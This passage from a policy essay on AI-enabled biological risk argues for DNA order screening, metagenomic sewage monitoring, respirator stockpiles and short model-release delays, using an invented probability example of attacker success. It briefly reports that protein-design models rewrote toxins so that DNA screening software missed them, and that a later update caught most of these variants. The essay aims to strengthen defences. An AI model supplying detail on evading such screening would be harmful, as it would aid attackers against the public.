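Warp Speed also shows that designing a vaccine can take far less time than testing, producing and distributing it. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials and production took most of the following year, and many countries waited much longer for doses. A better AI model might improve the design, but there was little time left to save at that stage.

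Parts of the attacker's work are slow too. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say these include obtaining materials, getting access to specialised equipment and learning practical skills that people rarely write down. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the central laboratory tasks.

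In an invented example, an attacker has to succeed at four independent steps and has an even chance at each. The chance of completing all four is about 6%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the total rises to 11%. If a supplier then blocks four out of five attempts to buy the DNA, whatever model the attacker uses, the total falls to about 2%. An attacker who can retry each step would do better. A model that raised all four steps to 90% would be far more dangerous, with a total of 66% before any screening.

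DNA screening is therefore a good defence to strengthen first. A DNA supplier compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Members of the main industry group have done this since 2009, but membership is voluntary, and an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen or can split an order among several suppliers. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the requirement didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules.

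Screening also has to keep up with AI. A Microsoft-led team (Wittmann et al.) reported in *Science* in October 2025 that protein-design models could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This resembles patching, except that a few dozen suppliers, rather than thousands of hospitals, had to install the update.

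Monitoring gives people more time to respond to an attack, though it can't prevent one. Laboratories already test sewage for particular viruses. A broader method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. If infections double every four days, raising the alarm 12 days earlier means that one-eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. Few places routinely use the broader method.

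Protective equipment has an advantage over vaccines because a good respirator filters out an airborne virus whether or not scientists have identified it. Factories can make respirators in advance, and reusable ones keep for years. Governments have nevertheless neglected them. In March 2020 the US health department said the country had about 1% of the masks it would need in a full-blown pandemic.

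Funding for resilience against AI is tiny compared with the damage it is meant to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's grants of up to £4 million must cover every kind of societal system, while Operation Warp Speed cost more than $10 billion for one disease. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, more than either, but the pledge doesn't specify how much will go to screening or respirators.

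### Where a month of delay is worth most

For software, the first few months are valuable because defenders can use the same model as attackers, and companies such as Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in that time. A longer delay helps less because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and other developers soon build models that find the same flaws. Withholding a strong cyber model also deprives hospitals and security teams of a tool they need. A short head start for defenders, with money for repairs, makes more sense than a long restriction.

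A month's delay is probably worth more in biology than in hacking. It shortens a multi-year exposure by only a small fraction, but the potential harm is much larger, and few people need a model's most dangerous knowledge of viruses, so the public loses less from the delay. The evidence that current models add much to the danger is weaker for biology than for hacking, which is a reason to restrict narrowly and keep testing.

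Governments could use the delay from restricting models to require every DNA supplier to screen its orders and to stockpile reusable respirators. Both measures are possible within a year or two and don't depend on a new vaccine. If governments do neither, the world will be no better prepared when an open-weight model with the same knowledge is eventually released.
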